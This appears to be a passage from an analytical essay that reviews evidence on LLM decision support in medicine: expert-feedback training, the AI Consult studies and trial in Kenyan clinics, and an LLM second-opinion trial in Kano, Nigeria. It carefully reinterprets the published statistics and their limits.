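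GPT-5.1 used the majority choice to draft a checklist for each question, one physician suggested changes, and another checked them. During reinforcement learning, a separate model scored answers against the checklist, instead of a reward model trained directly on the choices. The checklist has an advantage over a bare preference because it lists what made the answer better.

The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, at $24 an hour. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, it would cost about $126,000. The hours also seem low, at 5.4 minutes per question. That is about one minute per reading if the time covers all three choices as well as the checklist reviews, or about two minutes per review if it covers only the reviews. This is little time to check a medical answer, so the physicians may have missed errors.

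On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations that a model scores with checklists, a small model scored 5.2% before training. It scored 21.2% after training with the draft checklists and 22.9% with the physicians' revisions. The 1.7-point difference leaves out part of the physicians' contribution, because their choices had already shaped the drafts. The revisions helped more on the full HealthBench, where the score rose from 46.9% to 51.0%, but on a separate test of safety and ethics it fell from 85.3% to 81.7%. Lyu and colleagues also condensed the checklists into 119 reusable principles, which did about as well on the same questions. If that holds up elsewhere, developers could reuse expert feedback instead of paying for more with every new question. All these tests used written questions, and no patient or doctor relied on the answers.

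A reward model can also imitate expert feedback less accurately on some criteria than on others. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) compares a reward model with the consensus of clinicians on 521 pairs of answers. Where both had a preference, they agreed on which answer was clearer in all 152 pairs and on which was better organized in 70 of 72. On accuracy and completeness, they agreed in only 147 of 205, or 71.7%. Training on these scores would probably reward clarity more reliably than accuracy and completeness.

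*CLR-voyance* (2026) tested an automated judge for hospital inpatient decisions against four clinicians, who compared 1,000 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The judge's agreement with their pooled verdict had a kappa of 0.42, which the paper calls substantial but which is only moderate on the Landis–Koch scale it cites. The researchers also used the clinicians' annotations to adapt the judge's instructions, so the test wasn't fully independent.

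An expert's ordinary decisions can serve as feedback. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, used patient messages that one physician had sorted by urgency and by who should reply. They treated his choice as the preferred answer and the other option as the rejected one. They compared supervised fine-tuning alone with fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For Llama 3, the preference step raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74 on who should reply and from 0.79 to 0.91 on urgency. For the other model, Mistral, the urgency score fell from 0.87 to 0.85.

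This took little of the physician's time, since he only had to make the decisions once. But his judgment also defined the right answers in the test, so a higher score shows closer agreement with him, and another doctor might have sorted some messages differently. The researchers also left out ambiguous messages, where staff would presumably want the most help.

### The missing test with users

No published study seems to compare the same decision aid with and without the feedback step while people use it to make decisions, though one may exist in a specialist journal. The clinical studies above used only benchmarks or experts' judgments of finished text, so they are best read as proposals with laboratory evidence. The robot experiment did involve users, but it compared two ways of collecting feedback.

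A few studies come close. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians compared replies from a preference-tuned therapy model and its base model, without knowing which was which. They judged empathy, safety and five other qualities, but didn't use either model with a client.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, tuned one medical model in several ways on records from a Chinese hospital. One version only imitated example answers. Another had further reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the treatment in the record, which is a reward for accuracy and involves no ratings. The reinforcement-learning version had the best average score on automatic tests. Yet when two specialists reviewed 100 cases blind, they picked the imitation version as best 51.2%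 of the time and the reinforcement-learning version 26.2% of the time. (The rest went to the plan in the patient's record.)

Liu, Long and colleagues call the result exploratory because the specialists were co-authors of the study and their agreement was marginal. It suggests that accuracy can rise without a matching rise in expert approval. The experiments by Wen and colleagues found the reverse, with approval rising while accuracy stayed flat. Neither measure shows which plan would have been more likely to lead to a pregnancy.

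They also tried direct preference optimization, and found that more training with it can make the model much worse. The model chose the recorded type of fertility treatment in 75% of test cases after one pass through the preference data, but in 12% after two passes.

A proper test would give two groups of clinicians the same base model and interface, but only one group's model would be trained further on feedback. A third group would work unaided. The researchers would compare the three groups' decisions and record how often the aided clinicians followed right and wrong advice.

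In the opening worked example, assisted accuracy was 78.5%. Suppose feedback training leaves the adviser's accuracy at 90% but makes its answers more convincing, so that people follow 80% of the right advice instead of 70%, and 90% of the wrong advice instead of 60%. Assisted accuracy rises to 81.5%, even though people accept 50% more wrong answers. If the training also cuts the adviser's accuracy to 85%, assisted accuracy falls to about 77%, below the original 78.5%, and the clinicians might still rate the new version higher.

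A hospital would find it even more useful to also test a version built with the same number of expert hours spent on something other than ratings, such as writing example answers or correcting mistakes. If that version did as well, the hospital would have little reason to collect ratings.

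## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care clinics

Unlike the feedback-tuned models described above, AI Consult has been used in patient care. Kenyan clinics have used it since 2024, and researchers have tested it in a randomized trial. It runs on a finished commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so studies of it can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The clinics adapted the model with written instructions rather than further training.

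The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private social enterprise with 16 sites in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff who see patients are clinical officers, with three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no specialist to consult.

### How the alerts work

AI Consult runs in the background while a clinical officer fills in the electronic record. Whenever the officer moves out of an important field, such as the main complaint, diagnosis or medication, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. A green tick means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, although they can leave the plan unchanged.

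*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In early tests, the software checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The software also showed too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. People who see too many alerts begin to ignore them, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

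In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a useful alert. She had seen a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. She then got a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri also says that about half the recommendations she gets aren't especially helpful, though they are seldom wrong.

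Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, officers had to click a button and choose one of four kinds of feedback. The model's instructions didn't include Kenyan guidelines. Version 2, which runs automatically and has a summary of those guidelines, replaced it in January 2025. Results from one version don't necessarily apply to the other.

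### Harmful advice in 1,469 records

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective study of version 1's use between July and September 2024. Thirty Kenyan doctors reviewed a random sample of 1,469 consultations in which an officer had asked for the most detailed kind of feedback. They could see the officer's notes from before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

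Reviewers had a safety concern about 547 (37%) of the officers' own notes, and in 137 cases they judged the possible harm to be severe or life-threatening.

Reviewers judged that 99% of the model's guidance at least mostly matched local guidelines. Hallucinations, meaning fabricated or clinically inaccurate content, appeared in 3.4% of consultations. In one, the model expanded "FGC", short for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude.

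Reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained actively harmful recommendations, most often an inappropriate drug. Only 14 responses overall failed to match the guidelines, so at least 101 of the harmful ones fully or mostly matched them. Agreement with guidelines is therefore a weak test of whether advice is safe for a particular patient.

Officers adopted the harmful advice in 67 cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42, and didn't act on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients, but 67 cases are too few to rule out a low rate of harm. Even if harmful advice injured 4% of the patients whose officers adopted it, a group that small could still show no injuries.

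Agweyu and colleagues contrast the 58% with a figure of 22% for beneficial advice, since officers reduced a risk in their own notes in only 118 cases. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that officers were drawn to bad advice. The researchers audited the 37 most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who then changed nothing would count as adopting harmful advice, whereas doing the same after good advice would count as ignoring it. Officers made no changes in response to the model in 62% of consultations, so inaction alone would raise the 58% figure and lower the 22% figure.

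In 362 cases, officers kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice. This underreliance was about five times as common as overreliance in the sample, though the counts don't measure how serious each case was.

The measured rate of harm also depends on who judges the responses. According to Korom and colleagues, Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 cases from version 1 and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful by the audit's standard, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 3,000, so the later reviewers were almost certainly stricter. One reviewer accounted for ten of the 37 serious cases.

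The review had no control group. Officers also chose when to click the button, and they may have done so for their harder cases.

### Fewer errors on paper

Penda gave version 2 to 57 officers but not to 49 others between 30 January and 18 April 2025, assigning officers at random within each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over almost 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and seven of the 18 authors work there.

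To count errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They didn't know which officers had the tool, or that the study involved AI. They gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for the history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

In the main period, from 1 March, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in relative terms. The paper estimates that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that the treatment error rate fell from about 57% to 49%. The standard for treatment errors was demanding, since about half of visits contained one even with the tool. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary on the study, suggests that the high starting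 rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit.

When two of the doctors rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). But random disagreement doesn't explain the result, because it affects both groups and tends to hide a difference between them.

A preference that the doctors shared would be more worrying. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long for officers with the tool and 490 for the others. A reviewer with only the record can't distinguish an officer who never asked about a symptom from one who asked but didn't write down the answer. The largest improvement, 32% fewer history errors, is also the one that fuller notes could most easily produce. Prescriptions are less open to this problem because the record is closer to what the patient receives. Researchers can avoid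 the problem by having on-site physicians examine the same patients, as Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did in Nigeria for *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*.

Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, a larger reduction than the doctors' ratings showed. They suggest this may be because officers had learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

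The alert colours carried information about quality. The table shows how often the doctors found an error, by the last colour the software gave for that part of the visit. For officers without the tool, the software assigned colours but didn't show them.

| Last colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
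| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours therefore distinguish better decisions from worse ones, but doctors still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green. For the choice of tests, the colours made no clear difference.

### What the active rollout added

The tool had much less effect in its first month, when officers who could see the alerts ended 35–40% of their visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as officers who couldn't see them.

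From March, Penda worked to lower the rate of unresolved red alerts among officers who had the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached these officers, and managers told each officer how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in this group and stayed at 40% in the group without the tool. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month (interval from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction) and 13% in the main period.

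Korom and colleagues credit much of this to the coaching. That is plausible, but Penda also fixed slow responses and changed the alert thresholds during the first month, and officers had time to get used to the tool. The difference between the two periods for treatment errors is also not quite statistically significant, based on a rough calculation from the published intervals. The comparison group had no coaching or league tables, so the 13% reflects the combined effect of the software and the management effort.

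Officers with the tool also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%. They spent a median of 16.4 minutes with each patient, compared with 13.0 for officers without it. They rated only one in eight of the tool's responses, and gave 94.5% of those a thumbs up.

In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

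Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading guide to the quality of care. Patients who received a medicine that the reviewing doctors judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because people are happier when they leave with the drug they wanted.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested how version 2 of AI Consult affected patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Neither the patients nor the researchers who phoned them on days 3 and 14 knew which officers had the tool.

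The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, and two of them reviewed each event independently.

| | Assisted | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
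| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

From these counts alone, the odds of failure were 1.08 times as high with the tool as without it, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). News coverage can give opposite impressions depending on which figure it uses. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant.

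The adjustment accounts for each patient's clinic and officer, which matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an assisted officer and 401 saw an unaided one. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an assisted officer and 585 saw an unaided one. Random assignment didn't prevent this because the researchers randomized 103 officers rather than thousands of patients, and officers work at different clinics and see different numbers of patients.

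With invented numbers, it is easy to see how a helpful tool can look harmful:

| Invented clinics | Failures, assisted | Failures, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic. But most of the assisted patients are at Clinic A, where more patients get worse whoever treats them, so the combined failure rate is higher with the tool. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. Adjusting for the officer also helps keep a few busy officers with many failures from dominating the result.

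Something like this probably happened in the trial, but readers can't check directly because the main tables don't give failures by clinic. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and it comes from the trial's main analysis. But it is based on 196 failures, fewer than two per officer, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial doesn't show that the tool prevents treatment failures, but a useful benefit remains possible.

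### Better notes and similar outcomes

The same six physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note, and all three results were clearly significant. These are process measures, so they don't show whether patients benefited.

The panel's ratings call for caution, partly because officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. The University of Birmingham states that the panel didn't know who had used AI, but a panel can still give a higher rating to text that the model wrote. The researchers found little difference between the groups in the specific decisions they measured. Among patients with a fever, 76% of the assisted group and 79% of the unaided group got antibiotics. Correct use of antibiotics, diagnosis of high blood pressure and treatment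 of malnutrition didn't clearly differ either, though some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients.

Officers with the tool identified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes than officers without it (50% against 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had recognized some of these patients as already diabetic.

Antibiotic spending was an adjusted 15 US cents per patient lower with the tool (4 to 25 cents). Cheaper antibiotics could explain the saving. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial and looked at several types of medicine without correcting for the number of comparisons. The result is encouraging, but another trial would need to confirm it.

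Better care might barely change how many patients get worse, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. For a rough estimate combining the two studies, suppose the tool prevents 13% of treatment errors, as in the quality-improvement study, and that every treatment failure comes from such an error. If the prevented errors are as dangerous as the rest, failures would also fall by 13%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. Some failures have other causes, so the benefit would be smaller.

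Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10. The unaided group's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly what they had planned for, although they write that failures were rarer than expected. The benefit they planned for was unrealistic. With the trial's other assumptions, detecting a fall from 20 to 17.5 would take about 139,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need the same number to detect a meaningful difference.

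Some features of the trial may also have hidden a benefit. Unlike in the earlier study, no one made a special effort to get officers to act on the alerts. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they had learned. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some of the unaided officers had probably used AI Consult before. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, and a clinic with weaker care might gain more.

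### Red alerts that officers didn't fully follow

The physicians also examined 1,000 model outputs that came with a red alert. They rated 49.4% as definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% as mostly so. They judged 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate, and were neutral about the rest.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in 28.4% of cases.

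The panel must have judged at least 289 of the 573 partial responses unjustified, because it found 716 choices unjustified and officers fully followed or ignored the advice in only 427 cases. Since the panel considered most of the advice sound, the problem was probably that officers did only some of what it recommended. But they may have had reasons they didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

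The 4.2% rate of unsafe or inappropriate outputs isn't evidence of improvement over the 7.8% in the safety review, because the review used a different version, different questions and a sample of all responses. The 4.2% figure covers only red alerts, so it also excludes cases where the model gave a dangerous plan a green tick.

### Rare harms and the critics

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the assistance was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues are much less reassuring about LLMs in medicine in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (July 2026). Their main concern is autonomous triage, where a model decides how urgently a patient needs care with little or no involvement from a clinician.

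They argue that a missed brain bleed is far worse than an unnecessary scan, so a safe system should be more cautious when it has less information, asking more questions and sending more people for urgent care. They think current training doesn't teach this, because neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for identifying what the patient hasn't mentioned. They cite a set of 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which researchers cut the available history to 20%. The share of cases in which a model recognized that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

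Sivanathan and colleagues also argue that published tests leave out many of the hardest patients. One autonomous system agreed with clinicians on 96.3% of diagnoses when its confidence passed a set threshold, and on 87.0% when it did not. The researchers want developers to test systems with incomplete patient histories and to penalize dangerous misses more heavily than false alarms.

They use the Kenyan safety review as an example of how a good average can hide harm in a small share of cases, and they stress that clinicians adopted much of the harmful advice. The general point is right. Harmful advice reached the final notes in 4.6% of the reviewed consultations. If the same share applied to all 36,670 consultations in which officers used the tool that quarter, harmful advice would have reached the notes in around 1,700 of them.

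The example is weaker evidence about AI Consult than it looks, because Sivanathan and colleagues describe the review as prospective when it was retrospective, and the adoption rate includes cases where the model may only have endorsed the officer's existing plan. By the same arithmetic, officers reduced a risk in their notes in about 2,900 consultations. AI Consult also has a trained person who examines the patient, and its alerts can prompt officers for missing information, as Njeri's did. But it can't make up for everything an officer leaves out. In three of the 12 patient safety reports that staff filed during the quality-improvement study, the alerts couldn't have helped because the record was too thin or the patient had left early.

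The same reports include two deaths that the tool might have helped to prevent. In one, an officer without access to the alerts was treating a young adult with chest pain. In the other, the tool issued a red alert recommending oxygen for an infant with low oxygen, but the officer may never have seen it. The reviewers found no report in which the model's advice had created a new risk.

In the randomized trial, 14 assisted and 17 unaided patients died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction to almost twice the odds. An independent review linked none of these events to the tool. The trial's abstract calls the assistance safe, but the data better support the discussion section, which warns against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

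Even if that review was right about every case, with no related serious events among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be as many as 250 serious harms annually. The real number may be zero, and the tool may prevent more harm than it causes, but the trial was too small to settle either question. Follow-up also lasted only two weeks, too short to show what happens to someone whose high blood pressure or early cancer an officer missed.

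## A second opinion for health workers in Kano, Nigeria

The Kenyan trial did not establish whether better notes meant better care, partly because its panel read records without meeting the patients. In Kano, in northern Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues had a physician examine every patient as well.

The trial took place in two private clinics that belong to EHA Clinics. The advice went to community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma that concentrates on outreach, basic care and maternal health. In understaffed public clinics they may be the main provider. The trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists the model as a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, but the abstract of *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) lists it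 as GPT4. Both are finished commercial models, like the one used in Kenya.

### Two plans for the same patient

Each visit went through the same steps:

1. The health worker saw the patient and entered a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The plan could be conditional, such as a malaria drug only if the malaria test came back positive.
2. The software sent the note to the LLM, which replied in the role of a supervising physician. Its instructions listed the clinic's tests and treatment rules and asked for brief, high-priority advice.
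3. The worker revised the plan or left it alone, and the system kept both versions.
4. A physician saw the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and provided the actual treatment.
5. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
6. Later, usually that evening or the next day, the physician read all the results and rated the worker's two plans, without being told which was which.

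The fourth step catches information missing from the written record. Suppose a woman has a fever and the worker never asks whether it hurts to urinate. The plan to test for malaria fits the fever described in the note, so someone reading the note later has little reason to object. The LLM might suggest asking the question, but the note doesn't contain the answer. A physician who asks her may find a urinary infection that the plan missed.

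Physicians therefore had more information than the workers, which makes the workers' error rates look worse than they would if both had the same information. This applies to both plans, so it shouldn't distort the comparison between them. Using the same patient for both plans also avoids the problem of one group getting sicker patients. However, the study had no group of workers who reviewed their plans without feedback, so some of the revisions attributed to the LLM might have happened anyway.

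The study covered 660 visits between 30 January and 26 May 2025, with 21 health workers and eight physicians. Until 25 February, an error in the records system caused physicians to always rate the unassisted plan first. This favored the assisted plan, because in the correctly randomized visits, physicians were about seven percentage points less likely to judge a plan the less harmful one if they saw it first. With the error, the assisted plan would have appeared to lead by ten points instead of three.

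Abaluck and colleagues discarded the early ratings and used only the 491 visits with correctly randomized labels, of which about 450 had usable ratings. They kept all 660 visits for comparisons that don't depend on a physician's opinion of the two plans.

### Many changes and little improvement

In response to the LLM's feedback, the workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of visits, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. They said that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported an error in only 0.5%, so a developer who relied on these ratings would have seen almost nothing to fix. Yet in a survey at the end of their time in the study, 10 of 18 workers agreed that the feedback contained errors. Reporting an error during a visit required a written explanation, which probably discouraged them from doing so.

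The other judges' assessments were less favorable. The table gives one measure for each of the four, plus an extra row for the on-site physicians' ratings of the academics' cases. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Judge | Measure | Unassisted | Change with feedback (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | Any treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 points (−4.0 to +2.2) |
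| Agreement with the physician's plan | Lacks a drug that the physician prescribed | 65.6% | −1.4 (−3.0 to +0.2) |
| Laboratory tests | Wrong treatment for a tested condition | 7.4% | −0.4 (−1.2 to +0.4) |
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | Any treatment error | 63.4% | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Any treatment error | 93.2% | −3.6 (−13.0 to +5.8) |

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) registered an analysis plan before the study began, with four primary outcomes: any treatment error, a severe error, which treatment plan was better, and wrong treatment for the three tested conditions. None clearly improved. The academic review was a secondary outcome.

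Errors in 64% of the unassisted plans left plenty of room for improvement. The on-site physicians' interval also makes a drop of much more than four points unlikely, so the study wasn't too small to detect a large benefit. With feedback, the share of plans missing a medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But tests that the physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from about 8 to 10 per 100 patients, and diagnoses didn't improve.

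Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the benefit may lie in a few visits where very harmful mistakes are possible. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. They cite a fall of 1.1 points in the most harmful plans, significant at the 10% level, but their table shows a fall of 0.9 points, not marked as significant. The larger figure also appears in slides from September 2025, so it may come from an earlier analysis.

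Could the physicians have been prejudiced against AI? Those who ventured a guess identified the assisted plan 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. But they gave better ratings to plans they believed were assisted, which is the wrong direction for prejudice to explain the result. (They may also have assumed that the better plan must be the assisted one.)

Agreement with the physician's own plan is a cruder measure, since two good doctors can prescribe different drugs. The researchers grouped similar drugs and diagnoses before comparing plans. Even so, 81% of unassisted plans contained a drug the physician hadn't prescribed, and feedback lowered this by only about one percentage point. The average number of such drugs rose slightly, from 1.68 to 1.73 per patient.

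### What the laboratory tests caught

The result of a blood or urine test doesn't depend on how persuasive a note is, and it can reveal the physician's mistakes as well as the worker's. The next table shows how many positive results each plan's tests would have caught and how many tests would have found nothing. The second number includes tests for patients who had no relevant symptoms when the research staff screened them.

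| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a known result | 575 | 354 | 449 |
| Positive results | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Caught by unassisted plans | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Caught by assisted plans | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Caught by physicians' plans | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Found nothing, unassisted | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Found nothing, assisted | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Found nothing, physicians | 129 | 11 | 16 |

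In total, the unassisted plans would have caught 19 of the 79 positive results and the assisted plans 20. The physicians' plans would have caught 16, but they called for less than half as many tests that would have come back negative. The workers' plans would have caught more malaria mainly because they called for testing more than half of the patients for it, in a dry season when 2.6% had it. So the physicians' plans are a useful but imperfect standard, and a plan that differs from them isn't always worse.

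Feedback improved malaria testing by reducing unnecessary tests. It also led workers to order more tests for the other two conditions, but these were poorly targeted. It added a net 24 anemia tests with a known result, of which one was positive. Since 11% of all the screened adults had anemia, testing 24 of them at random would have found two or three cases. The numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance, and the tests are cheap enough that the extra testing could still be worth the money.

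The LLM was not at fault in the one malaria case that was handled worse after feedback. Its feedback was to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

Treatment errors were rare for these three conditions, at 7.4%, partly because most workers prescribed the drug only if a test was positive. This left less room for improvement on this measure than on the others.

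### Why the academic physicians disagreed

The academic reviewers were three doctors in Kano with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of them independently reviewed each of 59 patients. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower with assistance. They also judged the assisted plan less harmful more often than the unassisted one, by 25 percentage points.

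The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful, or had rated the two plans very differently. This might explain a large benefit, since feedback can help more when the first plan is bad, but it doesn't explain why the two sets of doctors disagreed about the same patients. The on-site physicians judged the unassisted plan less harmful slightly more often than the assisted one, by 7 points, although the interval is wide. A rough calculation suggests that the 32-point gap between the two groups is larger than chance would usually produce. The groups also agreed poorly on which plan was less harmful, with a kappa of 0.20 for one set of academic ratings and 0.29 for the other.

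The academics may have approved some errors they couldn't see, as raters did in the RLHF experiments, but they had more information than most people who review records. They could read the physician's note and all the test results as well as the worker's two plans. They also found serious errors in the physicians' own care in only two of the 59 visits, so they weren't dismissing the physicians' judgment in general.

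A manual check of the cases points to high blood pressure instead. The LLM often prompted workers to address it, and the academics gave this more credit than the on-site physicians did. The LLM was instructed to address high blood pressure only when there were signs of a severe heart condition, but the sample reply in the paper opens with a patient's reading of 163/107 and warns that the painkiller in her plan could raise her blood pressure further.

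Abaluck and colleagues leave open whether the academics or the physicians were right. The academics have more training and may know more about the long-term risks. The physicians had spoken to the patients and may have doubted that the patients would keep up the treatment, or thought it had little to do with why they came. High blood pressure usually needs treatment for years, and the LLM's instructions included a warning that return visits are rare. If patients don't come back, the physicians' lower rating is probably closer to the benefit they would get. A clinic that could follow up with patients would have more reason to side with the academics.

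### How well the workers filtered the advice

To see whether the workers took only the good advice, the researchers had GPT-5 list every change the LLM recommended, classify each by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's, and check whether the worker made the change.

The LLM recommended an average of 3.75 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have moved the plan closer to the physician's and 35% further away, while the rest had no clear direction. Workers followed 34% of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed moved the plan closer, barely more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. Compared with random selection, their choices added about one more change toward the physician's plan for every 14 patients.

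Dividing the published counts by type of recommendation gives a more mixed result:

| Type of recommendation | Per patient | Followed if it moved the plan closer | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 0.97 | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 0.92 | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 0.64 | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 1.16 | 24% | 23% |
| All | 3.76 | 37% | 34% |

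Workers were reasonably good at judging prescriptions and advice, but showed almost no ability to tell useful tests from useless ones. This doesn't show in the overall figure because many of the helpful recommendations concerned the patient's history and examination, and workers seldom acted on those, though they may have asked some of the questions without writing anything down. In the terms of the opening example, workers followed right advice 37% of the time and wrong advice 34%. They had far more to gain from using good advice than from resisting bad advice.

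Even the better filtering of prescriptions could make only a small difference. Patients started with about 2.7 mismatched drugs each, counting both extra and missing ones. Per patient, workers followed 0.25 prescription changes that moved the plan closer to a match and 0.15 that moved it further away, a net gain of 0.1. The direct count of mismatched drugs didn't fall, so GPT-5 may have labeled the changes a little too favorably.

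### Giving the LLM the physician's notes

Abaluck and colleagues tested whether the advice was poor because the workers' notes were poor. For 659 patients, they built artificial notes that combined the worker's diagnosis and plan with the physician's record of symptoms and examination. They sent these notes to the LLM with the original instructions and classified the new recommendations in the same way as before.

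Advice about laboratory tests improved. Recommendations that moved the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, while those that moved it away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Prescription advice barely changed. Across all types of advice, the LLM still made about 1.25 recommendations per patient that pointed away from the physician's plan, compared with 1.32 before.

Missing information therefore seems to be part of the problem, mostly for tests. It could be a larger part, since the physicians' records were probably incomplete too. But the comparison was fairly favourable to that explanation, because doctors tend to write down the symptoms that support their own diagnosis, which should have nudged the LLM towards the physician's plan.

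### How far the results apply

In slides on the study, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) point out that the workers knew nobody would carry out their plans. They faced no patient demanding antibiotics and had no reason to sell more drugs, so they may have planned more carefully than usual. Or they may have put less effort into a first draft that they knew the LLM would check. These workers were also better trained than average, and the study took place outside the malaria season, when cutting back on malaria tests would be riskier.

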